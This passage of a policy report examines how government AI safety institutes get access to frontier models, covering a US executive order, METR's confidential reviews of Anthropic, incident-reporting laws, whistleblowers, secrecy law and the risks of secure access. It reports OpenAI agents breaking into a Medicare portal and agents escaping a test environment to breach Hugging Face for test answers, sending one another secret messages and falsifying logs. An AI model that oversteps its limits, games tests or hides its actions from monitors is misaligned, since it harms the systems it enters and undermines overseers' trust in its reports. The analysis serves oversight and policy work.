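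Under the order, developers would give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted ...". Some accounts, including Breaking Defense (2026), wrongly describe this as 30 days before publication. If a developer gives a model to the NSA on 1 March and to the partners on 31 March, then sells it to everyone in June, the government has had it for three months before the public. If the developer skips the partners and sells directly, the order doesn't make clear when the 30 days would begin. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer only five. According to Tom's Hardware, an earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign in May, had allowed 90.

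The partners' role, in the order's words, is to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". An earlier section directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber defence tools, including covered models where appropriate. Besides testing, then, this channel is also meant to give defenders a head start with the same model that attackers will later try to use. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software flaws. Anthropic had done something similar with Mythos Preview that spring, but it chose the recipients itself, whereas under the order the government has a say. Early access to the best model on the market is worth money, and the order contains no criteria for choosing between two banks or two security firms that both want it.

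Under the last clause of Section 3, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The clause covers only what is "in this section", so it prevents the agencies from using this framework as a licensing system but doesn't restrict powers that the government holds under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

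Breaking Defense argued that there is "no opting-out of the NSA oversight", because the order's instruction to build the benchmark is separate from the voluntary framework. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the benchmark more mildly, as one "against which industry may assess their models". The order's text partly supports Breaking Defense, since the agencies must develop and maintain the benchmark, and the NSA's director can designate a model without any company's consent. But the order gives the NSA no way to obtain an unreleased model that a company does not share. If a company stays out, the NSA would have to wait for the release and test what any customer can buy, by which time a warning would have lost most of its value.

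The two American channels overlap without matching.

| | CAISI's agreements | Framework under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities covered | National security capabilities and risks in general | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Lead for the government | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | Treasury, the NSA and CISA; the NSA's director designates the models |
| Time of access | Before and after public release; NIST announced no set period | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
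| What can follow | Feedback and voluntary improvements | Early access for partners that the developer and the government choose together |
| Power to insist on access | None | None in the order itself |

A model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, however dangerous it was. CAISI's agreements are broad enough to cover such a model, so they still matter for biology and chemistry even if the NSA takes over the most serious cyber testing. If two parts of government were concerned about the same model, its developer could face a separate request for access from each, with different secrecy rules. NIST's consulting role in designing the framework gives it an obvious opportunity to align the two.

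### What confidential material adds

An institute with a copy of a model can learn a good deal about what the model does, but much less about how the company uses and supervises it. METR is a nonprofit evaluator, not a government institute, but its work with Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 gives the clearest evidence so far of how much an outsider's judgement changes after reading a company's private information.

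Anthropic produces its risk reports in two versions, an internal one and a public one with some passages removed. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes a chain of claims about misalignment, the danger of a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. It also argues that if some misalignment has slipped through, other defences will probably limit the damage. That claim depends on monitoring inside the company, and is weaker if the monitoring misses a lot. Automated systems review records of what the models have done, and other controls block certain actions before they happen.

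METR's reviewers read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

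The confidential material left the verdict at "low" but changed the reason for it. That difference is important for a government because if a model is safe only because it can't yet do much damage, the reassurance lasts only until a more capable model arrives. Good monitoring could keep working for longer. Someone who read only the public report would have seen the same verdict but been too confident in the reasons for it.

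Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without checking it against logs or interviews. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or remove any part. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made small edits to wording and method during Anthropic's review of the text but did not change their conclusions. A right of veto can make reviewers cautious even if it is never used, but the bluntness of the result suggests that it had little effect here.

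Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, then changed the terms, announcing that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Outsiders with deep access would review the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. The company also set conditions for evaluators, including expertise in testing frontier models and independence, which rules out holding equity in the company they evaluate.

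METR's first results under high access, released on 5 November, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August the company had told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this statement with what METR had disclosed about the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

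None of this makes the public sentence false, but a reader would take "not yet" to mean a comfortable margin, and there was hardly any margin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An official estimating how soon the next dangerous capability will arrive would want to know that.

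METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on deeper access, but much of what the evaluators learned could not be shared with readers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to tell readers when Anthropic removed something and whether the findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evaluators remained uncertain even with all the evidence, because much of what was removed had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure.

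Ajeya Cotra had objected to this kind of arrangement a few weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepts that outside evaluators have a useful role, but thinks the science doesn't yet support talk of auditing and verifying. An auditor needs a clear claim and an agreed way of checking it. For the risk that people lose control of AI, nobody has settled how to measure it, and companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could prove wrong. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests. If so, an evaluator who reads the secret evidence and announces a verdict is asking the public to trust a judgement, and other researchers can't improve on methods they can't see.

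Her objection is strong for questions such as misalignment and research speed-up, where experts with the same evidence disagree. It is weaker for a narrow cyber test, where the model either gets into the network or doesn't. It also applies more to an evaluator that speaks to the public than to an institute that warns a cyber agency, since the agency may be able to see the evidence. Outside reviews also don't always depend on hidden material. In its pilot with four companies, METR noted that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), the evaluators had the unredacted report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 along with other materials, and judged that the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

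Most of this evidence comes from a single company that chose to let evaluators in. A more secretive developer might have a wider gap between its public and private accounts, or it might have less written down. The main implication for the institutes concerns the kind of access they negotiate, because testing a copy of the model could not have revealed the withheld monitoring examples or the private estimate of research speed. The published outline of CAISI's agreements mentions information-sharing but describes only model testing in any detail.

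### What the company leaves out

Some of the most useful facts about a company's safety are not about any one model. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safeguard against biological weapons. The safeguard is a set of classifiers, programs that block a model from answering dangerous requests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges.

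Those numbers count the exchanges that went unfiltered and aren't evidence that anyone tried to build a weapon. An institute that tested the public product during those months could have found the classifiers working perfectly, because the gap was in a different route to the model. It would have learned of the problem only if Anthropic had noticed and reported it, or if the agreement had let the institute examine every route.

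The company also controls the timing of the test, and a company close to a launch has reason to keep it short because a competitor may launch first. A few weeks are enough for some questions, since an institute can run an automated hacking exercise dozens of times in parallel. A study of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory takes longer, because it has to recruit the novices and wait for the experiments. Explaining a strange result can also be slow. Eleven weeks passed between UK AISI's first report on Mythos 5 and the two investigations of why the model had behaved as it did. A model tested under the American order would have reached the trusted partners long before then, unless the developer chose to wait.

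The largest gap is internal deployment. Pre-release testing is based on the assumption that a model starts to matter when it is released, but a company can use a model for its own coding and research as soon as it is useful. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was one it called only "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 but weaker in some areas. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no plans to release it. An agreement that takes effect only when a company prepares a launch never applies to such a model.

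In the meantime, the model may do something harmful within the company or to people outside it, and the safeguards on the public product don't necessarily apply to internal use. Another danger is that the model may speed up work on its successor. In both cases, defenders lose time. If a company uses a model for three months before an institute first sees it, a software maintainer or a hospital network loses three months it could have spent preparing.

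Companies sometimes voluntarily give outsiders access to internal models. CAISI's evaluations had included unreleased models by May 2026, although NIST didn't disclose which ones or how long the companies had been using them. METR's pilot examined agents at work inside four companies from mid-February to mid-March. Both CAISI and METR saw what the companies had agreed to show them.

Anthropic's August report describes a review that the company carries out before deploying a new model internally. That would be a natural point to involve an institute too. Developers could fairly object that such a model is unfinished, that its abilities may change with further training, and that repeated tests would take up staff time on both sides. A short first test at that stage, with a fuller one before release, would address much of this objection. Executive Order 14409 allows this, since a developer may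 approach the government about a model that is still "under development", but the developer decides when to make that first approach.

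## Reporting required by law

Under the voluntary agreements, developers decide when to approach a government and what to show it, but a few laws now require some reporting. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report to the EU AI Office, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires them to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adds a third recipient from 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. Britain has no equivalent because its plans for a testing law lapsed.

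Most of these duties are to report incidents, and developers only sometimes have to report that a model has become capable of something dangerous.

### The federal rule of 2023

The one American rule that was mainly about capabilities no longer exists. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government when they were training or planning to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They also had to describe how they protected the weights and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring these reports every quarter and giving companies 30 days to answer follow-up questions. The bureau had not finished the rule when the order ended, and no compulsory federal rule has replaced the order.

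### What the laws require

| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Trigger | Training above 10^25 operations; release of such a model; a serious incident | A "critical safety incident"; an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same definition of an incident; similar assessments |
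| Content | A full report on the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards; for incidents, what happened, the harm and the model's part in it | For incidents, the date, why it qualifies, a short statement and whether internal use was involved; for assessments, a summary | The same four items for incidents |
| Deadline | Two weeks for passing the computing threshold; by release for the model report; 2 to 15 days for incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; normally every three months for assessments | 72 hours; 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
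| Recipient | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and security interests | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised summaries from 2027 | Annual public reports from 2028 |
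| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European duties are the most extensive. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, which is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

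The Code is also the only one of these texts under which a government receives a detailed account of every new top model. Signatories send the AI Office a "Safety and Security Model Report" with their evaluation results and their reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the European market, so it may come too late to give defenders time to prepare. The notice about computing power can come earlier, but it contains little about what the model can do. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The proposal did not change the date from which the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models, 2 August 2026.

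The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. An early dispute supports this objection. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law in releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it, and state officials would not tell Fortune (2026) whether they were investigating.

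Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's law in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), described the final version as closer to California's law but with a much shorter deadline. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the final text dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and lowered the fines. The fine amounts in the table come from eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

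The state laws face federal opposition. Hochul first signed the RAISE Act days after President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI, as the National Law Review noted. An executive order can't overturn a state law by itself; that takes Congress or a court. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) still listed California, New York and Illinois as having enacted incident-reporting laws.

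### Emergency managers, bank supervisors and duplicate reports

Of the three recipients in the table, only the EU AI Office resembles a safety institute. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and hire people who understand the results. California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, though it has years of experience with cyber incidents because those firms must report them to it within 72 hours.

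The two state agencies can receive a four-item report without deep knowledge of AI, but they need that knowledge to judge whether a strange episode in a company's test environment is a warning sign. They can hire people with that expertise, and Michael Chen, a contributor to *Trust but Verify*, has since gone to work for the Californian office. But it would be wasteful for every state to build its own evaluation team when CAISI already has one.

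According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), California's law allows the emergency office and the attorney general to share incident reports with the federal government, the governor, the legislature and appropriate state agencies. They don't have to, and CAISI has no right to a copy. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticised some state laws for restricting what agencies may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal AI use. Those assessments are probably the state reports most relevant to national security, because they concern models that nobody outside the company has seen.

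One serious incident could soon require four reports, to the EU, California, New York and Illinois, on different deadlines. This adds only modest work for a company, because the state laws share a definition and California and New York require the same four items. It is a bigger problem for the agencies receiving the reports, which may count one event several times or each assume that a better-equipped agency is dealing with it. California and New York both allow their agencies to accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own, as the law firm Davis Polk noted of the New York act. This would remove most of the duplication if a suitable federal rule existed. Until then, a shared case number and an automatic copy to CAISI would prevent much of the duplication and confusion.

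### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The company later reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

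Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, using an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message about a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

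If 12 August counts as the date of discovery, SB 53 would have set a reporting deadline of 27 August. But the breach probably didn't qualify as a critical safety incident, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the law's threshold for catastrophe. Even a timely report would have gone to the California state government, and the law doesn't list foreign governments among those the state may share it with. The RAISE Act was not yet in force. Its 72-hour rule would have set a deadline of 15 August, but it is equally doubtful that the breach would have counted.

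The European Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have fallen on 17 August. OpenAI could have argued that the breach wasn't serious enough, or that an agent used only internally fell outside rules written for models on the European market. A report would have gone to EU authorities, who could have warned the Australian government but had no duty to. Biden's order, had it survived, would have required companies to report test results but set no deadline for telling the victim of a breach.

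None of these laws would reliably have told Australia sooner. Under them, information goes to the government that regulates the developer, but the people running the portal were the ones who needed it. Data-breach laws don't solve this either, because they usually require the organisation that held the data to report the breach, and in this case that organisation didn't know about it. A rule that a developer must promptly notify anyone whose systems its agents have entered would have shortened the 29 days. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI had recorded the breach, or the nine days the message took to travel through the Australian government. The remedy for that last delay is mostly a contact point that developers know about and somebody watches round the clock, which a safety institute could provide.

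### The Hugging Face breach

The second incident happened while OpenAI was internally testing the hacking ability of agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to get the answers to the test.

The public first learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had attacked it. KQED reported that the agent took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on 21 July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). In its later technical report, OpenAI wrote that it had detected the unexpected behaviour and investigated. According to the same report, the first signs appeared well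 before the breach. Agents began to communicate with one another in unexpected ways in May, and in early July they caused an outage in one of the company's internal systems.

It is hard to establish how much OpenAI understood at each point. The company let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reported that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had handled the problem. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told the newspaper that OpenAI had seen red flags and "continued business as usual".

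A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't cover the period before, when the developer hasn't noticed the incident or has mistaken it for a technical fault. Such a deadline can even reward poor monitoring, just as a duty to hand over test results can discourage testing. The European Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for serious incidents as well as report them. A regulator can enforce that requirement only if it can inspect the monitoring itself, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that a public report may make the monitoring look better than it is.

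California's law also led to no report after the discovery. Jonathan Snow of the emergency office testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, from bodily injury up to a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

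Arnold and Llerena assessed the conditions of this fourth category in July. They thought the test probably didn't rule the incident out, because OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking on a set task and not to provoke an attack on a real company. Deception was harder to judge, since nobody outside yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They considered the last condition, a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the most difficult to meet. In late August, more than two weeks after the emergency office had given its view, METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, which makes the case for deception considerably stronger.

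This order of events supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism. The law makes the first report depend on whether an incident involved deception or showed a greater danger to the public, but often only an investigation can establish that. They want companies to report unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures, even when no harm has followed. A company could send a brief notice at once and a fuller account after dealing with the problem. Agencies would get powers to investigate, because a date and a short statement don't show how hard the test environment was to escape or whether similar incidents had happened before.

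There is a case for keeping the law narrow. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises it for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. Broader rules could also overwhelm a small agency with trivial reports. But this is less of a concern when a report takes four short answers, and a break-in at another company by a developer's own agents is not trivial. Breadth is a more serious problem in Europe, where the reports are longer and the fines much larger.

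In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an act it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the breach, and that investigation doesn't depend on the company having filed a report. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. The rules revive the idea of a "kill switch" from a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

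### Employees as finders

When a company hasn't reported a danger, an employee may still know about it but may have a lot to lose by speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use this case in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* to explain a gap in ordinary whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law, even though many of the risks that worry AI researchers aren't illegal. When they wrote in August 2026, federal protection for AI workers had been proposed in Congress but not enacted.

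SB 53 forbids developers to punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. "Federal authority" would plausibly include CAISI, although the law does not name it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

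The law's weakness is that its whistleblower protections cover only some employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The enacted text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would usually qualify, but an engineer who found alarming logs while repairing a server might not, even though she could well be the first to see them.

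New York's final act has no whistleblower protections of its own. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of the AI Act. Its protection is strongest for people who work in Europe, but most of the leading developers' staff work elsewhere. The AI Office has also run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

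OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the dismissals on 2 October. A week later the three published a letter about their dismissals, and OpenAI responded publicly, calling the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't describe what the three had done.

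The researchers give a very different account in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Korbak said the company told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. They also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

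Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can act out of concern for safety and still break a rule on confidential material. OpenAI has published too little to show which rule it had in mind, and the researchers clearly benefit if their own version is believed. SB 53 might not settle the dispute even if all the facts were known. The law's protection may not cover disclosures to METR, because METR is a private nonprofit and not the attorney general or a federal authority.

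Government institutes face a similar problem whenever they test a model, because their staff need to ask the developer's researchers what a result means. A researcher who isn't sure which questions she may answer has good reason, after October, to say as little as possible. An access agreement could reduce that risk by naming the staff who may speak to the testers and the subjects they may discuss, and by ruling out punishment for answers within those limits.

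## Protecting the information and the models under test

An access agreement can specify what a company's researchers may tell an institute's testers. The company will also want to know who else will see the information and who is responsible for the model while the testers have it. A leak could give the company's methods to a rival or a working attack to a criminal. If sharing is voluntary, a company that suffers a leak can share less next time.

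An institute may have to disclose information lawfully, in response to a freedom-of-information request or a court order. Spies and dishonest employees may steal the information or the model itself. A model can also harm outsiders during a test, even if no information leaks. The law protects fairly well against unwanted disclosure and deters theft somewhat, but it does almost nothing to contain a model that misbehaves.

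### Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law

A confidentiality agreement is a contract that sets out who may see the material, what they may do with it and when they must destroy it. It can cover things that no statute mentions, such as the launch date of an unannounced model. But it mainly binds the people who signed it, and a public body can't use a contract to escape freedom-of-information law or a court order. The company can usually sue for a breach only after the information has been disclosed.

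Trade-secret law applies even to people who haven't signed a confidentiality agreement. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect, a definition that a model's weights and training methods easily meet. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without authority can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be dismissed. The Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for a foreign government, and Britain's National Security Act 2023 created a similar offence.

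These laws protect what is valuable to a company, which is often different from what is dangerous to the public. If an outside researcher finds a way around a model's safeguards, the method isn't the developer's trade secret, even if it could do great harm. Trade-secret law also doesn't stop another company from independently discovering the same capability.

### Freedom-of-information law

CAISI and UK AISI belong to government departments, so anyone can ask for their records. The US Freedom of Information Act and Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 let officials refuse requests on several grounds.

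| What the institute wants to withhold | American law | British law |
|---|---|---|
| A company's confidential information | Exemption 4, for trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person" | Section 41, for information received in confidence; section 43, for trade secrets and commercial harm, subject to a public-interest test |
| National security information | Exemption 1, but only if officials have properly classified it | Section 24, subject to a public-interest test; section 23, an absolute exemption for material from or about the intelligence agencies |
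| Internal advice and drafts | Exemption 5, which protects opinions better than facts | Sections 35 and 36, usually subject to a public-interest test |

Reports that a company gives the US government are fairly safe from release under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A confidentiality agreement can't override the Act, but it is good evidence of such a promise.

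The institute's own test results are harder to protect. When CAISI's staff find that a model can break into a certain kind of network, that finding is the agency's own analysis. American courts have generally not treated such analysis as "obtained from a person" unless releasing it would reveal what the company had supplied. Section 41 has the same limit, though sections 24 and 43 give British officials other grounds for refusing disclosure.

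American officials can't withhold an unclassified record just because releasing it would be dangerous. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court stopped the Navy from using an exemption for personnel rules to withhold safety data about stored explosives. The Court noted that the government had other tools, including classification. An American institute with an alarming test result therefore has a legal reason to classify it, even when sharing it more widely would help defenders.

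Cooperative research and development agreements offer a partial alternative. A federal laboratory that does joint research with a company under such an agreement can withhold the results for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had the company supplied them. CAISI would have this protection only if its agreements took that form. Even then, the rule protects commercial secrets, so it might not cover a dangerous finding that has no value to a competitor.

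An exemption from public requests doesn't stop a court from ordering disclosure in a lawsuit. Someone harmed by an AI system could sue the developer and seek the institute's test results as evidence. A judge can limit who reads the documents, and the government can object on national security grounds, but the company can't be sure in advance that either will happen. The US Critical Infrastructure Information Act protects information about infrastructure security that companies voluntarily give to the Department of Homeland Security. It exempts the information from public requests and restricts its use in civil suits. The Act doesn't cover a report sent only to NIST, and it is unclear how much information about AI capabilities would qualify.

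### Classification and its cost

American officials classify information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may then see it, and they must store and discuss it in approved places. Classification gives stronger protection than a contract, and it also brings the finding within Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act. Britain has a comparable system, but a "secret" marking there doesn't by itself justify refusing a freedom of information request, and officials must still show that an exemption applies.

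The US government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. It may classify its copy of a company's cyber or biological test results, but the company's own copy stays unclassified and its engineers can still discuss the results. The main exception is nuclear weapon design information, which the Atomic Energy Act restricts even when a private person produces it.

Most of the people who could reduce the harm have no clearance. They include volunteers who maintain widely used software, hospital network managers and the staff of companies that make DNA to order. The same goes for the developer's foreign researchers, so the institute may be unable to explain a finding to the people who would have to retrain the model. Outside scientists can't check the finding either. If a classified biology test contains a wrong answer or measures the wrong skill, few people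 are in a position to notice, and the error may pass into the next test. (Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to hold an institute to account.)

An institute could write the kind of trimmed version that Hersman expects for secret reports. The institute would classify the exact method and the model's full answers but tell defenders which kind of attack has become easier and what to fix. This works well for a software flaw, because the maintainer needs to know about the flaw but not which model found it. It works less well in biology, because a description detailed enough to improve the screening of DNA orders might also help someone evade the screening.

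### How depth of access changes the risk

Legal penalties may deter the theft of model weights, but they can't recover weights that have been stolen. The most detailed recent study of how to give outsiders access safely is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from RUSI, a defence and security think tank in London. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It lists seven threats, plus "weaponisation" as a possible outcome, and rates how much each kind of access contributes to each one. A high rating means the access is a primary route for the threat and an attack would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps noticeably, and a low rating means its contribution is limited or indirect.

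The table applies their matrix to an institute that only queries a model through an interface and to one that can read its weights.

| Threat | What happens | Querying the model | Reading its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy | Medium | High |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Low | Medium |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by adding a back door | Not applicable | Not applicable |
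| Jailbreak | Someone gets round the safeguards | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material gets out by mistake | Low | High |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals a tester's login | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | The access stays open after the test and someone exploits it | Medium | Not applicable |
| Weaponisation | Someone uses the model's abilities to do harm | Medium | Medium |

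When an institute tests a model by querying it, the model stays on the developer's computers, and the developer can cut off a suspicious user. Theft is still possible through distillation, which means sending a model a very large number of questions and training a copy on the answers. In 2025, OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models. A stolen login is a more ordinary danger. Hurel and colleagues recommend multifactor authentication, credentials that expire automatically, a time limit on the test and a log of every session.

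Logging exposes a government institute's tests to any developer that can read the log. The developer could then train its next model on the questions or learn what the government is worried about. An institute can't run a classified test through a company's ordinary interface. It needs either a sealed environment that both sides trust or a copy of the model in a government facility.

A copy of the weights solves that problem but makes a mistake much more harmful. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The recommended protections for weights include hardware that keeps them sealed while the model runs, systems that block exports, and security screening for staff. An institute that holds a copy can usually alter it as well as read it, and in the matrix, the ability to alter a model is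 rated the most dangerous kind of access, mainly because a change could affect every later user. That risk is smaller for an institute's private copy, unless the altered version leaks or goes back to the developer.

Stolen weights could lead to much greater damage than a jailbreak, since a thief who has them can try to train the safeguards away. The jailbreak row therefore doesn't show that querying a model is riskier than holding its weights, because the ratings measure how much the access contributes to a threat, not how much damage could follow. The matrix places evaluation results among the less risky kinds of access overall but rates them high for accidental exposure, so an institute that receives only written reports still needs good security.

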